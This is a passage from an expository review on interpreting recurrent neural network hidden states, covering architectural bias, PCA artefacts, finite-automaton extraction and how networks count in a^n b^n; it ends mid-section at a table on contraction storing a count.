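Small weights are enough to make C less than 1. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so C is at most a quarter of the largest factor by which the recurrent matrix U stretches any vector. A logistic network therefore contracts whenever that factor is below 4. Fewer than 1 in 300 random two-by-two matrices with entries like Kolen's have a factor above 4, so his result did not depend on a lucky choice of weights.

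Contraction explains why histories with the same ending lead to nearby states. For these states to form separate clusters, the maps for different words must also send the space to regions that don't overlap. Suppose a single unit has a state h between 0 and 1, and that word A changes h to h/3 while word B changes it to h/3 + 2/3. After A, the state lies between 0 and 1/3, and after B it lies between 2/3 and 1. The word before that splits each region into two separate parts. For example, histories that end in AB fall between 2/3 and 7/9, and those that end in BB fall between 8/9 and 1. The third word from the end splits each part again, and so on. A cluster tree of these states would have branches within branches, much like a tree of grammatical categories, even if A and B occurred at random.

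Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén prove a general version of this result in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*. If all the maps contract and the output doesn't change too abruptly with the state, a Markov model, which uses only the last L symbols, can imitate the network to any chosen accuracy, provided L is large enough. Conversely, a network with small weights can imitate any model with a fixed, finite memory.

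Structure that is present before training is usually called architectural bias. The term comes from Christiansen and Chater (1999). In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, they compared a network's hidden states before and after training using discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate labelled groups of points. They found some useful organisation before training but did not explain where it came from.

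### How well an untrained network can predict

The explanation came in 2004 from Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, who also measured how useful the early clusters are for prediction. An untrained network's own outputs are no help here, because its output weights are random. They therefore kept the network's hidden states and replaced its output layer with simple counting, in what they call a neural prediction machine:

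1. Run the training sequence through the network with its weights frozen, and save the states.
2. Divide the state space into as many as 300 regions with a standard clustering method.
3. Count how often each symbol comes next when the state is in each region.
4. On new data, find the region of the current state and predict the next symbol from that region's counts.

The counts come from the training data, but the recurrent weights are untrained, so all the machine's memory of earlier symbols comes from the random network. Tiňo and his co-authors compared the machine with variable memory length Markov models, which lengthen the context only where doing so would noticeably change the prediction.

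They tested the models on two sequences of four symbols. One recorded 10,000 changes in the intensity of a laser in a chaotic regime, which a model with finite memory can predict well. The other consisted of strings from a nested language, in which each 1 is matched by a later 3 and each 2 by a later 4, in reverse order. For example, 1243 is correct because the 4 matches the 2 and the 3 matches the 1. Subjects and verbs match in the same way in a centre-embedded sentence. A model with finite memory can't handle this language in general, because matching symbols can be any distance apart.

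The table gives the average surprise per symbol. A model that rates all four symbols as equally likely scores 1, and one that predicts perfectly scores 0. The networks had 16 hidden units, and their scores are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Prediction machine, untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network's own outputs | 0.14 | 0.52 |
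| Prediction machine, trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, the untrained network provided nearly all the predictive power, and long training lowered the score by only 0.03. On the nested language, Tiňo and colleagues estimated that the best possible score is 0.477. Training lowered the prediction machine's score from 0.68 to 0.51, more than four-fifths of the way to that limit, so the recurrent weights learned something about nesting that a fading memory of recent symbols could not supply. Untrained networks also gained much more than trained ones from dividing the state space finely. After training, between 20 and 140 regions were enough, which suggests that the states had moved into groups that fitted the task better.

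These results set a specific baseline that a trained network should beat, because architectural bias alone could produce a high score or a tidy cluster tree. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén add that the choice of Markov model affects the comparison. Some studies of language processing had compared trained networks with models that always look back the same number of words, which are often weaker than variable-length models.

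### What contraction predicts for Elman's sentences

The contraction result also leads to predictions about Elman's plots. The argument below is mathematical, and no experiment on his network supports it.

In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the first "chases" follows "boy" and the second follows "who". Even an untrained network will generally put them at different points, because the preceding states differ. The nouns after the two verbs will differ too, though by less. A simplified network shows the pattern. Leave out the squashing function and let each word multiply the previous state by r, a number between 0 and 1, before it adds its own vector W. The state after any word is then

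h_t = W_t + r W_(t-1) + r² W_(t-2) + ...

Apart from smaller terms, the hidden states at the two occurrences of "chases" differ by r(W_who - W_boy), and those at the two object nouns differ by r²(W_who - W_boy). The states for both words of the relative clause are therefore shifted in the same direction, as Elman described, although the shift shrinks from the verb to the noun and the network has learned nothing about clauses.

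The path's return to the main clause does not require learning either. In "boy who chases boy chases boy", the main verb comes directly after "boy", just as it does in "boy chases boy", so contraction should bring the hidden states at the two main verbs close together. The return could therefore reflect either clause depth or just the preceding word.

The second relative clause in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy" provides a better test. The word sequences ending at the main verb and the first embedded verb share only their last word, "chases", while those ending at the first and second embedded verbs share their last four, "chases boy who chases". In both comparisons, the state just before the shared words follows "boy" in one sequence and "who" in the other. With C at 0.5, the limit on the displacement between the two embedded verbs is therefore about an eighth of the limit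 on the displacement between the main verb and the first embedded verb. If the network encodes depth by adding a similar displacement at each level, the two displacements should be about equal. The separate place of the second relative clause in Elman's plot favours his reading, but the two distances would have to be measured to settle the question.

A different word order would better separate the two explanations. In "boy who boy chases chases boy", the embedded verb follows "boy" and the main verb follows another verb. If the displacement reflects depth, the embedded verb should move and the main verb should stay near its position in the simple sentence. If it reflects the preceding word, the opposite should happen. Elman's pair with "who boys chase" has this word order, but he plotted it only along component 2, to look for grammatical number.

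The number result is much harder to explain without learning. On component 2, the gap between "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase" persists up to the main verb and closes there. Simple forgetting would produce the reverse. The two phrases share their last three words, so contraction with C at 0.5 would leave at most an eighth of the gap between the first nouns, and a new gap should open at the main verb, where the inputs differ. Only one component shows the observed pattern, and a single axis can make a gap look steadier than it is, but the timing fits what the network needs for agreement.

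Rohde and Plaut report that Elman's starting weights were no larger than 0.001 in magnitude. A 70-by-70 matrix of such weights can multiply a vector's length by at most 0.07, and the logistic function's slope, which is at most 1/4, lowers this limit to 0.0175 per word. After the three words "who boys chase", the untrained network would retain at most about five millionths of the difference between "boy" and "boys", so only training could have preserved a visible difference for that long.

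The same calculation complicates the case of clause depth. With weights this small, the word before "chases" would hardly affect the state, so a noticeable displacement also required training to enlarge the weights. But training had to enlarge the recurrent weights anyway for the network to keep track of number. With larger weights, earlier words leave stronger traces in the state, whether or not the predictions depend on them. The displacement could therefore be a by-product of learning to track number.

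Tiny weights may also explain why Elman saw no discernible structure before training, while Kolen saw clusters. If Rohde and Plaut's figure is right, changing the current word after the first few words of a sentence would alter each hidden activation by only about a millionth. On an ordinary plot, all the states would appear as one dot. PCA would still find the directions of greatest variance, because it works at any scale, and an automatically scaled axis would spread the states across the page.

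### Has anyone run this control?

No published study appears to have plotted the paths of Elman's matched sentences in an untrained copy of his network. The closest work on how the states are organised is by Čerňanský, Makula and Beňušková (2007, listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography). They trained simple recurrent networks to predict the next word in data with recursive linguistic structures, and used prediction machines to compare the state space before and after training.

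Before training, the clusters corresponded roughly to the contexts of a variable-length Markov model over individual words. After training, the network still predicted from a variable stretch of recent history, but it had learned to treat words of the same category and grammatical subcategory alike. This held for shallow nesting, at depths comparable to those people can handle.

The finding supports Elman's claim that his network learned categories such as noun and verb. It is weaker evidence that a displaced path represents a clause as a unit, because a model that stores only the recent categories "noun, who, verb" could also put the next noun in a different place from a noun in a main clause. A test to separate these two explanations would need to compare histories with the same recent categories but different clause depths.

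Echo state networks are another kind of control, because their recurrent weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. *Real-Time Parallel Processing of Grammatical Structure in the Fronto-Striatal System* reports that Tong and colleagues found such networks as good at next-word prediction as trained SRNs. If so, good predictions alone don't show that training has reorganised the hidden states, since the output layer may be using traces of the input that a random network would also keep. However, two networks that predict equally well can have paths with quite different shapes, so the result doesn't show whether training changes those shapes. Other attempts to model sentence processing with echo state networks have had mixed results.

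### Curves that come from PCA

PCA can also make a path look more ordered than it is. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied this effect in *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* (2018). A random walk moves in a new, random direction at each step, so its only structure is that each point lies near the last one. Yet when the walk is long and the space has many dimensions, its projections onto the principal components are smooth curves.

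In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The positions that PCA assigns to the points depend only on these distances, so every such walk produces nearly the same picture. If the walk has T steps, the coordinate along component number k follows a cosine wave,

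coordinate at step t ∝ cos(π k t / T)

and component k accounts for a share 6/(π² k²) of the variance. The first component therefore gets 61% and the second 15%. Plotted against each other, they trace a parabola, because cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) - 1. An analyst might take this clean arc for an orderly process with a beginning, a turning point and an end.

Shinn (2023) described a related problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. If the data vary smoothly over time, the principal components can look like waves even though nothing in the data oscillates.

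Elman's plots are not very vulnerable to either effect, because he computed his components from the states of thousands of short sentences and his paths jump back and forth between nouns and verbs. The risk is greater when a gated network processes a long text. With update gates near 1, a GRU's states can drift slowly over 20 words or more, and a smooth arc through the text might reflect only that drift. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on artificial paths that match the real ones in length and smoothness but have no grammatical content.

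### Choosing among 70 components

A search like Elman's can succeed by chance. Suppose an irrelevant component has a 5% chance of showing a pattern the analyst would accept as a sign of number or depth. Among 70 such components, an average of 3.5 would show such a pattern, and if the components were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 97%. At the same 5% rate, about 120 of the 2,415 pairs of components would also show one.

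Repeating the comparison with other words quickly lowers these odds. If a component has nothing to do with number, each new gap should point the same way as the first only half the time. The chance of ten further independent matches is 1 in 1,024, so fewer than one in ten searches of 70 components would turn up a false match. Elman's language has only four singular-plural noun pairs, but one could also vary the relative clause and the verbs. Those comparisons would share words and so not be fully independent, so more of them would be needed.

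Choosing an axis because it separates labelled states makes the problem worse. In 70 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide any 71 points in general position into any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. Elman's ten sentences contain only 47 words in total. If their distinct states are in general position, some direction would separate them under almost any labelling, so a clean separation would mean little. A discriminant analysis must therefore find its directions in one set of sentences and test them in another.

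Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 and 2025 that the variance a feature takes up reflects how simple it is and how early the network learned it more than how much the network relies on it. In Elman's network, number appeared on component 2 and depth on component 11. This does not show that the network relied more on number, because the simpler distinction could have the larger variance even if the network used both equally well. An analyst who keeps only the first few components will tend to find simple features and miss complicated ones.

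### What should repeat when a network is trained again

Some differences between trained networks are trivial. The hidden units have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections does not change the predictions. With logistic units, one can also replace any unit's activation h with 1 - h and adjust the weights to compensate. Both operations preserve all distances between states, so a PCA plot would look the same, except that an axis might be flipped. If deeper clauses lie further left in one network's plot and further right in another's, the two networks could still represent depth in the same way.

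Retraining from new random weights can produce deeper differences. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared thousands of networks trained on simple tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of the hidden states varied considerably between network designs, but the arrangement of the fixed points and the routes between them were often the same. Networks trained on sentences may not share their fixed points, since these were not language tasks. But the result suggests that the way a difference between singular and plural persists is more likely to repeat across networks than the exact shape of a clause's path.

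Claims about a path should therefore use measures that do not depend on the axes. For grammatical number, one can measure how the distance between two matched sentences changes from word to word, both in the full state space and along a direction estimated from other sentences. For depth, one can divide the length of the second displacement by that of the first. This ratio should be near 1 if the code for depth is steady and near C³ under contraction. Each network then yields a single value, so trained and untrained networks can be compared directly.

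### Controls for a path study

A study that tested Elman's interpretations in this way would need several steps that his own analysis lacked:

1. Save the starting weights, train at least ten networks from different starting points, and run the same sentences through every network before and after training.
2. Include random networks with larger weights, since a network with tiny weights forgets too fast to be a fair comparison. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix U gives random weights of the right size.
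3. Train other networks on the same words in scrambled order. They will have learned the word frequencies but no grammar, so any structure they share with the main networks does not come from grammar.
4. Compare the predictions with those of a variable-length Markov model and of a prediction machine from an untrained network.
5. Vary the nouns, verbs and relative clauses, and include sentences in which the preceding word and the clause depth would push the path in different directions.
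6. Choose the axes from half the sentences and test them on the other half. State how many axes the search covered, and report distances in the full space as well.
7. For long texts, repeat the analysis on artificial paths that are equally smooth.

A pattern that passed all seven would very probably result from learning the grammar. The network might still not use it, and to find out, the experimenter has to change the state and observe the predictions. If a known automaton generates the language, the experimenter can also check the pattern against the exact distinctions between histories that the task requires.

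## Checks against known finite-state machines

When an automaton generates the training sequences, the experimenter knows which histories a perfect predictor must distinguish. It can treat two histories alike if the same continuations can follow both with the same probabilities. The smallest automaton for a language has one state, or node, for each group of such equivalent histories. The experimenter generates strings by walking randomly through the automaton, trains a network to predict the next symbol, and labels each hidden state with the automaton's current node. If the network has learned the automaton, these labels should explain how its hidden states are arranged.

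### Graded state machines

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, ran this check with the Reber grammar:

| Node | Letters that can follow, and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to node 1, P to node 2 |
| 1 | S back to node 1, X to node 3 |
| 2 | T back to node 2, V to node 4 |
| 3 | X to node 2, S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3, V to node 5 |
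| 5 | end of string |

Each letter occurs in two places in the grammar, so the current letter alone never determines the node. A simple recurrent network (SRN) with three hidden units learned from 60,000 strings. The experimenters then tested it on 70,000 strings of random letters, 0.3% of which were grammatical, counting a letter as predicted if its output was above 0.3. The network predicted every letter of the grammatical strings and failed to predict at least one letter in each of the others. It also made no errors on grammatical strings of more than 100 letters.

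In a cluster tree, the hidden states fell into groups that matched the nodes of the finite-state machine, regardless of which letter the network had just read. Within each group, smaller branches separated the states by the route taken to the node. For example, the states at node 5 divided into those reached through VV, PS and SXS, even though the string must end after any of them.

Larger networks predicted just as well without matching the nodes so neatly. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, report that a network with 15 hidden units had several clusters each for nodes 1, 2 and 3, depending on the transition that had led there. So a mismatch between clusters and nodes doesn't mean that a network has failed to learn the language. S and X can follow both node 1 and node 3, and some networks with only three hidden units gave these two nodes almost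 the same hidden state. Those networks could not tell the first X in a string from the second, which leads to a different node.

The match in the small network is weak evidence of learning, because the last two letters are enough to produce it, as in Kolen's random network. In a harder version of the task, which requires a longer memory, the experimenters trained a 15-unit network on 21 of the 43 grammatical strings with three to eight letters. After TSSXXV, either P or V can follow, but after TSSSXXV only V can, because a P would make the string too long. The network predicted correctly after both, even though their last five letters are the same. In 165 predictions on the 22 strings it had not seen, it predicted a wrong letter 10 times and missed one of two possible letters another 10 times.

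Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also followed a network's outputs during training and found that it gradually learned to use more context. At first the outputs were closest to the overall letter frequencies, then to the best predictions from the current letter alone, and later to predictions from two, three, four and five letters.

Both papers tested a dependency that resembles number agreement. Each string begins with T or P, continues with a string from a version of the Reber grammar, and ends with the letter it began with. An automaton needs two copies of the inner grammar for this, one for each first letter. If the inner probabilities are the same in both copies, the first letter helps predict only the last letter. Training then makes the first letter harder to remember, because it pushes the network towards the same outputs in both copies, which tends to make the hidden states alike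 too.

In the 1989 experiment, a network that had read 2.4 million letters predicted the two possible endings about equally. Cleeremans and colleagues then made the inner probabilities depend slightly on the first letter. After this training, the network predicted the right ending in 66.9% of test strings and the wrong one in 11.3%, even though the test strings came from the unbiased version. In 1991, with more training and an inner grammar without loops, the figures for the right ending were 75% without the bias and 100% with it. The researchers argue that English is like the biased version, since a plural subject changes which words are likely inside the relative clause.

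Inside the embedded string, hidden states for the same position lay close together even when the first letter differed, and closer than states for different positions after the same first letter. The researchers wrote that the first letter only "shades" the state. They called such a network a graded state machine because its states can be partly alike, whereas two nodes of an ordinary automaton are either identical or different. One set of weights can therefore process both copies of the inner grammar, while a small difference in the state preserves the first letter. The displaced clauses in Elman's plots are similar, but here the network clearly needs the difference to predict the last letter.

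### From regions to an automaton

A cluster tree suggests an automaton without specifying one. To obtain a machine that can process new strings, researchers divide the state space into regions and record how the network moves between them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe a common recipe for networks that judge whether a string belongs to a language:

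1. Run a sample of strings through the network and save the hidden state after every symbol. Note whether the string so far belongs to the language.
2. Divide the hidden states into k regions with k-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. They set k to 20.
3. Make the region that contains the network's starting state the initial node.
4. Mark a region as accepting if most of the strings that end there belong to the language.
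5. For each region and each symbol, find where the next hidden states fall, and draw an arrow to the region that most of them reach.
6. Minimise the result by merging nodes that no continuation can tell apart.

Because step 5 takes a majority vote, the extracted automaton is always deterministic, even when the same symbol takes states in one region to different regions. If a symbol takes 60 of a region's states to one region and 40 to another, the automaton records only the move made by the 60.

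### "Fool's Gold"

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that a finite-state machine extracted from a network may reflect the analyst's choice of regions more than the network. One of his examples is a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the system doubles the number and drops the whole-number part, so 0.4 becomes 0.8 and 0.8 becomes 0.6. Each state has exactly one successor.

Suppose one analyst divides the interval into thirds, called A, B and C, and another divides it into halves, called L and R. Starting from 0.1, they would record the following:

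| State | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirds | A | A | B | C | B | A |
| Halves | L | L | L | R | R | L |

Doubling stretches A, the interval from 0 to 1/3, over the interval from 0 to 2/3, so A can lead to A or B. Similarly, B can lead to A or C, and C can lead to B or C. The first analyst therefore obtains a three-node automaton whose small grammar forbids AC, BB and CA. The second analyst divides the same system into halves, L and R. Doubling stretches each half over the whole interval, so each can lead to L or R. The resulting automaton allows every sequence of L and R, and a single node would be enough to describe it.

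Both automata also appear to move at random, although the system is deterministic. The states 0.1 and 0.2 are both in A, but one leads to A and the other to B. Smaller regions only postpone the problem, because the distance between nearby states doubles at each step. With 1,000 equal regions, the points in any one of them spread over the whole interval within ten steps. Kolen showed the same effect in a network with three hidden units. He started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01, and after 50 steps they had spread over the entire attractor.

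His objection rests on the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input. Two hidden states can be very close and still produce different outputs for some future input.

In Kolen's other main example, a point moves round a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. Each revolution gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Over all speeds, these strings form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise, because recognising it requires counting. With three regions instead of two, the language is not context-free. Kolen concluded that the observer's choice of regions determines how complex the system appears. That choice is more limited for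 a trained network, because the network has its own output, whereas the observer is free to invent one for the point.

### Regions drawn from the network's own output

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) start from the boundary the network has learned between accepted and rejected strings. If a symbol sends some points of a region to one region and some to another, their method splits the region by destination. It repeats this until every region has a single successor for each symbol. Each split separates only states that some future input would distinguish, which meets the definition Kolen asked for. Blair and Pollack prove that if the splitting stops, the automaton agrees with the network on every string. On the doubling system the splitting would never stop, whether it began with halves or thirds, so neither analyst's automaton would pass this test.

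A computer has to approximate the state space with a grid, and on a grid the splitting always stops eventually, so Blair and Pollack ran the method on a coarse grid and a fine one. If the automaton stays small as the grid gets finer, the network's language is probably regular, meaning some finite automaton recognises it exactly. If it keeps growing, the language is probably not regular. They trained networks with two hidden units on seven small data sets that Tomita published in 1982, each of which fits a simple regular language over two symbols. One of these languages allows no more than two of a given symbol in a row. The table gives the number of nodes in the largest automaton, for networks 4 and 6 after further training.

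| Tomita language | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 |

Networks 1, 4, 5 and 6 appear to have learned regular languages. The other three did not, even after 10,000 passes through the data. They classified all their training strings correctly, but with rules that no finite automaton can express. A small automaton extracted from one of these three would therefore have been an inaccurate description of the network.

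Network 5's automaton had seven nodes, but the network's hidden states looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters. Network 4 became regular between its 371st and 372nd pass through the data. Its weights moved by only 0.004, but its automaton shrank from a maximum of 2,564 nodes to 4.

The grid is practical only for very small networks, since 200 points per unit would make it far too large for a network with 100 units. Merrill and Tsilivis propose state merging, which doesn't need a grid. The method first builds a tree with one node for each distinct prefix of the sample strings, labelled by whether the network accepts that prefix. It then merges two nodes if their labels match and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99. Finally, it minimises the result as before. Nobody has to choose the number of regions in advance.

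Merrill and Tsilivis tested this method on SRNs with 100 hidden units that recognised the Tomita languages without error. It recovered the right automaton from 300 strings of length ten in all five runs for languages 1 to 6. For language 7 it did so in three runs, with a mean accuracy of 99.6% across all five. The k-means method also succeeded on languages 1 to 6, but its accuracy on language 7 was 57%.

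The extracted automaton still depends on the threshold. With a very loose threshold, the automaton for the Tomita 2 language (repetitions of "ab") accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant nodes, which minimisation reduced to the correct two. It is therefore safer to divide the states too finely than too coarsely, because minimisation can merge redundant nodes but cannot restore a lost distinction.

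Longer training also made extraction easier. A network trained on Tomita 6 was fully accurate after 2 passes through its data, but the method needed far fewer strings to find the right automaton after 20 passes. For languages 1 to 6, the number of nodes before minimisation tended to fall as training continued. This suggests that the network kept learning to treat equivalent histories alike long after its accuracy had stopped improving. Merrill and Tsilivis suspect that growing weights push the units towards their extreme values, though they call this speculative.

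Kolen worried that a small difference could grow until it changed the output, and none of these extractions tests for this directly. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tested for it by disturbing the states. They trained SRNs with 20 hidden units and added random noise to the units' inputs. The active units settled near +1 or -1, where the squashing function is almost flat and noise has little effect. A network trained on Tomita 3 had eight compact clusters, which minimisation reduced to the correct five nodes. When the experimenters pushed its state out of a cluster, it returned to the expected clusters within a few symbols. In tests on Tomita 3 and one other language, such networks also remained fully accurate on strings of a million symbols, although no training string had more than 100.

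Here each symbol's map shrinks small differences within a cluster while keeping the clusters apart, so the states behave like the nodes of an automaton. But Oliva and Lago-Fernández produced this behaviour by training with noise, so their result answers Kolen's objection only for networks trained that way. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

### Do hidden states cluster in ordinary networks?

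Extraction by clustering assumes that hidden states with the same meaning form clusters. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption, which they call the clustering hypothesis, on 59 regular languages, most of them from random automata with up to 12 nodes. For each language they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of SRN, in three sizes and two runs each. One kind of SRN used the squashing function tanh, and the other used ReLU, which turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its activations have no upper limit. Of the 1,416 networks, 1,350 reached an accuracy of at least 80%. The researchers labelled about 10,000 hidden states per network, each with the corresponding node of the automaton. For the LSTMs, they combined the hidden and cell states.

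Their measure, ambiguity, is 0 if a cluster contains states from only one node and 1 if it contains equal shares from all of them. For a cluster c and an automaton with Q nodes,

ambiguity(c) = -Σ_q p(q) log_Q p(q)

where p(q) is the share of the cluster's states that belong to node q. If an automaton has four nodes and a cluster is split evenly between two of them, the ambiguity is 0.5.

| Method | Networks with zero ambiguity |
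|---|---|
| Logistic regression, given the node labels | 1,235 (91%) |
| Linear discriminant analysis, given the node labels | 1,003 (74%) |
| k-means with eight clusters per node, no labels | 783 (58%) |

Logistic regression and discriminant analysis look for flat boundaries between labelled groups. With 10,000 states and at most a few hundred dimensions, a perfect separation is very unlikely to arise by chance, so most of these networks encoded the nodes. Clustering without labels is a stricter test, and more than four in ten networks failed it. Ambiguity with k-means still averaged only 0.018, but it reached 0.67 in the worst case. Another method, mean shift, reached zero ambiguity in 99% of networks, but it used up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 states, and clusters that small are almost certain to be pure.

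k-means needed at least four clusters per node to do well. This agrees with the 15-unit network of 1991, which also had several clusters for one node. The type of network mattered too, with GRUs forming the clearest clusters and SRNs with ReLU the least clear. Muškardin and colleagues also followed one SRN, one LSTM and one GRU through training, and ambiguity fell as accuracy rose in all three (rank correlations of -0.87, -0.96 and -0.90). This is some evidence that the clusters come from learning, although they do not report the same scores for a full set of untrained networks.

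### Networks that imitate hidden Markov models

In the automata so far, an observer can work out the current node from the symbols. This is harder with a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a few unobserved states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines how a network with continuous states could produce such output. At every step, its networks receive random noise and emit one of three symbols. They are trained to match the output statistics of the hidden Markov model.

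The trained networks had the single fixed point and noise-driven orbits described earlier, rather than a separate attractor for each state of the model. Their dynamics appeared discrete because the hidden state moved along an orbit at uneven speed. In slow regions, it stayed for more than eight steps on average before the most probable symbol changed. Noise eventually carried it into a neighbouring zone where small perturbations had large effects, and from there it moved almost deterministically to the next slow region.

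In a network that imitated a model with two states, two groups of three units triggered these moves. When the experimenters silenced a group, the hidden state could not leave its current region. When they doubled the group's activity, the state overshot the next region. Changing the input noise to unrelated units left the switching intact. These results are much stronger evidence for the mechanism than the shape of the plotted path.

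The slow regions did not correspond one to one with the model's states. As the researchers increased the number of states in a chain from two to five, the networks formed no additional slow regions. The networks produced the finer gradations by changing how the output weights aligned with the orbit. Someone who counted clusters would therefore have underestimated the number of states in the model.

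### Belief states

A network that reads a hidden Markov model's output has a different task from one that generates it. It cannot see the source's state, so the best it can do is assign a probability to each possibility. This list of probabilities is the belief state. If b(i) is the current probability of state i, and P(j, x | i) is the probability that a source in state i emits symbol x and moves to state j, then the belief after reading x is

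b_new(j) = Σ_i b(i) P(j, x | i) / Σ_k Σ_i b(i) P(k, x | i)

Suppose a source has two states. State 1 emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" otherwise, and state 2 does the reverse. After each symbol, the source switches state with probability 0.1. A reader who starts with no information gives state 1 a probability of 0.5. Reading "a" raises this to 0.8, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.74. After two symbols, the probability of state 1 is:

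| Symbols read | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|
| aa | 0.84 |
| ba | 0.57 |
| ab | 0.43 |
| bb | 0.16 |

Longer histories give more values, so the ideal predictor for this source has infinitely many belief states, even though the source itself has only two states. For a source with three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The Reber grammar is a special case because a reader always knows the current node, so every belief lies at a corner. Discrete clusters are therefore the right expectation for a known automaton but may be the wrong one for other sources.

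In 2024, Shai and colleagues proposed that a network trained to predict the next symbol should mirror the geometry of these beliefs. In the simplest form of this prediction, some matrix A and vector c recover the belief from the hidden state h:

b ≈ A h + c

Shai and colleagues tested the idea on transformers, which process a sequence without a recurrent state, and found the predicted geometry in their activations. Riechers, Elliott and Shai reported in 2025 that recurrent networks trained on next-symbol prediction also represent beliefs about the source of the symbols.

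Recurrent networks need an extra control here, because architectural bias can produce a similar geometry. In the untrained unit from the earlier example, one symbol changes h to h/3 and the other changes it to h/3 + 2/3. If "b" has the first map, "a" has the second and h starts at 0.5, the unit's values after aa, ba, ab and bb are 0.94, 0.72, 0.28 and 0.06, which is the same order as the beliefs in the table. The widest gap between the unit's values is in the middle, where the beliefs are closest together. A straight line would still predict the beliefs from this unit quite well (correlation 0.97), though the unit has learned nothing about the source.

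A better test would use a source where histories with the same recent symbols can lead to different beliefs. For example, suppose a source emits 1s only in runs of even length, separated by 0s. A 0 followed by five 1s and a 0 followed by six 1s end in the same five symbols, but another 0 can come next only after the six 1s.

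## Counting and nesting explained by fixed points

To predict runs of even length, a network only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and a small automaton can do that. Centre-embedded sentences are harder. In "boys who girl who dogs chase sees hear", three subjects come before any verb, so the network has to keep track of how many verbs are still missing. The simplest language that requires this is a^n b^n, which consists of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always with as many b's as a's. Each a can be thought of as a subject and each b as a verb, with grammatical number, meaning and everything else removed.

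No finite-state automaton can handle this language for every n. If an automaton with k nodes reads k + 1 a's in a row, it must visit some node twice, say after i a's and again after j a's. From that node it behaves the same way in both cases, so if it correctly accepts i b's after i a's, it also wrongly accepts i b's after j a's.

An automaton can still handle the language up to a fixed limit. Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that 22 nodes are enough for every n up to 10, but such an automaton has no node for an eleventh a. The usual remedy is a stack, a memory that a machine adds to and removes from only at the top. The machine puts a symbol on the stack for each a and takes one off for each b. The symbols are all alike here, so a counter would work just as well.

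### Twenty networks trained on a^n b^n

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks with two hidden units each to predict the next symbol in a stream of strings, each made of n a's followed by n b's. The number of a's varies at random, so a network can't predict when the first b will come. After that b, the network should predict n - 1 more b's and then the a that begins the next string. Most of the 356 training strings were short, with 129 at n = 1 and only 7 at n = 11. Wiles and Elman trained the networks using backpropagation through time, tracing each error back through eight earlier steps.

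| Symbols read in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Nine networks correct up to n = 7; one reached n = 11 |
| 2 million | Four networks correct up to n = 12; one reached n = 18 |
| 3 million | No network correct beyond n = 11 |

At each stage, most networks without a solution had learned to predict that the current symbol would repeat. Many of the successful networks reverted to this rule with further training. New groups of 20 networks gave similar results, again with at least one network that reached about n = 18.

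The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its abstract gives a training range of n = 1 to 12, while the body gives 1 to 11. The abstract and results section give n = 18 as the highest count the best network reached, but the discussion gives 21. The later review by Wiles and colleagues gives 11 and 18. By any of these figures, the network handled strings well beyond its training range, which an automaton with one node per training count could not do.

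Both of the network's hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find a counter, a unit whose activation would rise or fall steadily with each a. As the network read a's, the first unit's activation oscillated in smaller and smaller swings. At the first b, that unit became inactive and the second began to oscillate in wider and wider swings. After the right number of b's, the second unit crossed the boundary for predicting an a. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

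### How contraction can store a count

Contraction appeared in the earlier sections as a form of forgetting, because it shrinks the differences between histories. But it doesn't erase them, and a later expansion can bring them back. Suppose the state starts at a distance of 1 from a fixed point, each a multiplies its position by -0.7, and each b divides it by -0.7:

| Symbol read | (start) | a | a | a | b | b | b |
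|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | -0.7 | 0.49 | -0.343 | 0.49 | -0.7 | 1 |

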